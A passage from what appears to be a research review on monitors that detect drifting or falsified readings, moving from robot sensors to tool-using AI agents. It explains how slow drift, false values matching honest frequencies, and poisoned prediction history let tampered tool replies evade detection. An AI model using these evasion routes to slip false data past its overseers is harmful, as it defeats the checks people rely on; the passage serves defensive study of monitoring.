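Hong's conclusion that drift which swings back and forth is fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitor calls for caution. None of the detectors caught it, and Hong's explanation is that positive and negative deviations cancel out. But the detectors used squared errors, which can't cancel in that way. The oscillating drift was also much smaller than the steady drift. At the same $\varepsilon$, steady drift reached $700\varepsilon$ by the end of an episode, while the oscillation never exceeded $\varepsilon$. A fair comparison would give both the same maximum.

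The second is a false-alarm rate of 12 to 44% for Walker2d. Hong measured it under the weakest drift rather than under no drift, and the readings were off by 0.07 by the end of the episode, so some of those alarms may have been correct. Hong also reports that a cumulative-sum test raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift, because the normal prediction errors changed over time. Adding up prediction errors can therefore increase false alarms when a monitor's baseline is slightly out of date.

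### From sensor readings to text

The effect of normal noise on detection should carry over to text, and so should the danger of waiting for more evidence.

The exact thresholds and delays for robots don't apply to tool-using agents. A robot produces the same kinds of readings hundreds of times in a row, and physics usually makes one reading resemble the next. An agent may call a tool only twice, and an order's status can jump from "shipped" to "delivered" with nothing in between. A one-character change can turn a $38 refund into a $98 one, while a completely reworded delivery note may mean the same thing. None of these experiments included an attacker who chose false readings to match the predictions.

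Gradual drift across many runs can still go undetected. Suppose a supplier's tool raises the price of a kettle by 1% each week, and the shop's monitor allows a 5% difference from the previous week. The monitor would never raise an alarm, even though a $38 kettle would cost almost $64 after a year. Comparing each price with the original would trigger an alarm in the fifth week, but it would also flag increases caused by genuine inflation.

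### False values that look normal

A monitor can't recognise a false value if honest replies in the same situation contain that value just as often. For any rule that uses only the reply and its context, the detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ satisfy

$$d - f \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_o \big|P_{\text{false}}(o) - P_{\text{true}}(o)\big|$$

where $P_{\text{false}}$ and $P_{\text{true}}$ are the distributions of false and honest replies in that context. If an attacker chooses false order statuses with the same frequencies as honest ones, the right side is zero. No threshold or larger language model can then do better than chance without another source of information.

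Attackers usually want a specific result, which helps the monitor detect tampering. Suppose every tampered parcel record is marked "lost", compared with 2% of honest ones. A rule that flags every record marked "lost" would catch all the tampering and flag only 2% of honest records. But if one record in 1,000 is tampered with, only about one alarm in 21 would be real.

Dip and colleagues found that learned rules are poor at catching wrong values that look plausible. Their test service returned a single count of catalogue records, and most of its faults produced a believable but wrong number. Outcome contracts flagged 6.2% of runs without a fault but only 3.5% of runs with one. The same kind of rules did far better in Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, where more of the faults broke a visible pattern.

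Normal ranges can also be extremely wide. When Dip and colleagues sent slightly misnamed filters to 15 public research services, ten ignored at least one filter and returned the unfiltered count without a warning. One count was 691 times too large. A monitor that can't estimate how many records to expect is unlikely to flag even that count. A language model that judged the replies alone hardly helped, and 71.7% of answers were still wrong. When the model was also given the results of extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of clean ones.

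### When the predictor reads the same false history

A world model predicts each reply from earlier replies, including any that an attacker has changed. Suppose the attacker shows the kettle's price as $78 every time the assistant reads order 4417. The first reading raises no alarm, because the model has no information about the price. By the second reading, the model's input includes $78, so it might give the false first digit, 7, a probability of 0.98 and the true one, 3, a probability of 0.001. The false price would then have a surprisal of 0.02 nats. If the tool returned the true price instead, the surprisal would be 6.91 nats, and the monitor would flag the correct reply.

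A bad reply can also distort later expectations, as the error messages did in the retail experiment by Xu, Pedersen and colleagues. Similarly, when Domberg and Schildbach pushed a simulated spacecraft sideways, the predictions were wrong at first but slowly adjusted to its new path, although it was still moving away from its landing site. Surprise may therefore rise when something changes and then fade, even if the problem remains. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *False Prophets* that world models used as checks can also be misled.

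The runs used to set a threshold can contain bad data too. Naagarajan and Streif found that their monitor remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly successful runs were failures. But those were ordinary failures, so the finding may not hold when an attacker repeatedly plants the same false value.

One defence is to keep suspicious replies out of the predictor's history. In the single-sensor driving tests, Zollicoffer and colleagues' system did this by continuing from its last trusted state after rejecting an image. An agent's monitor could likewise set aside a flagged order record until another source confirmed it. But if the record was genuine, the monitor's information about the order would be out of date, and the next genuine reply might also raise a false alarm. A false record that never raised an alarm would still enter the history, and only independent evidence, such as the payment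 provider's record of the $47.50, could expose it.
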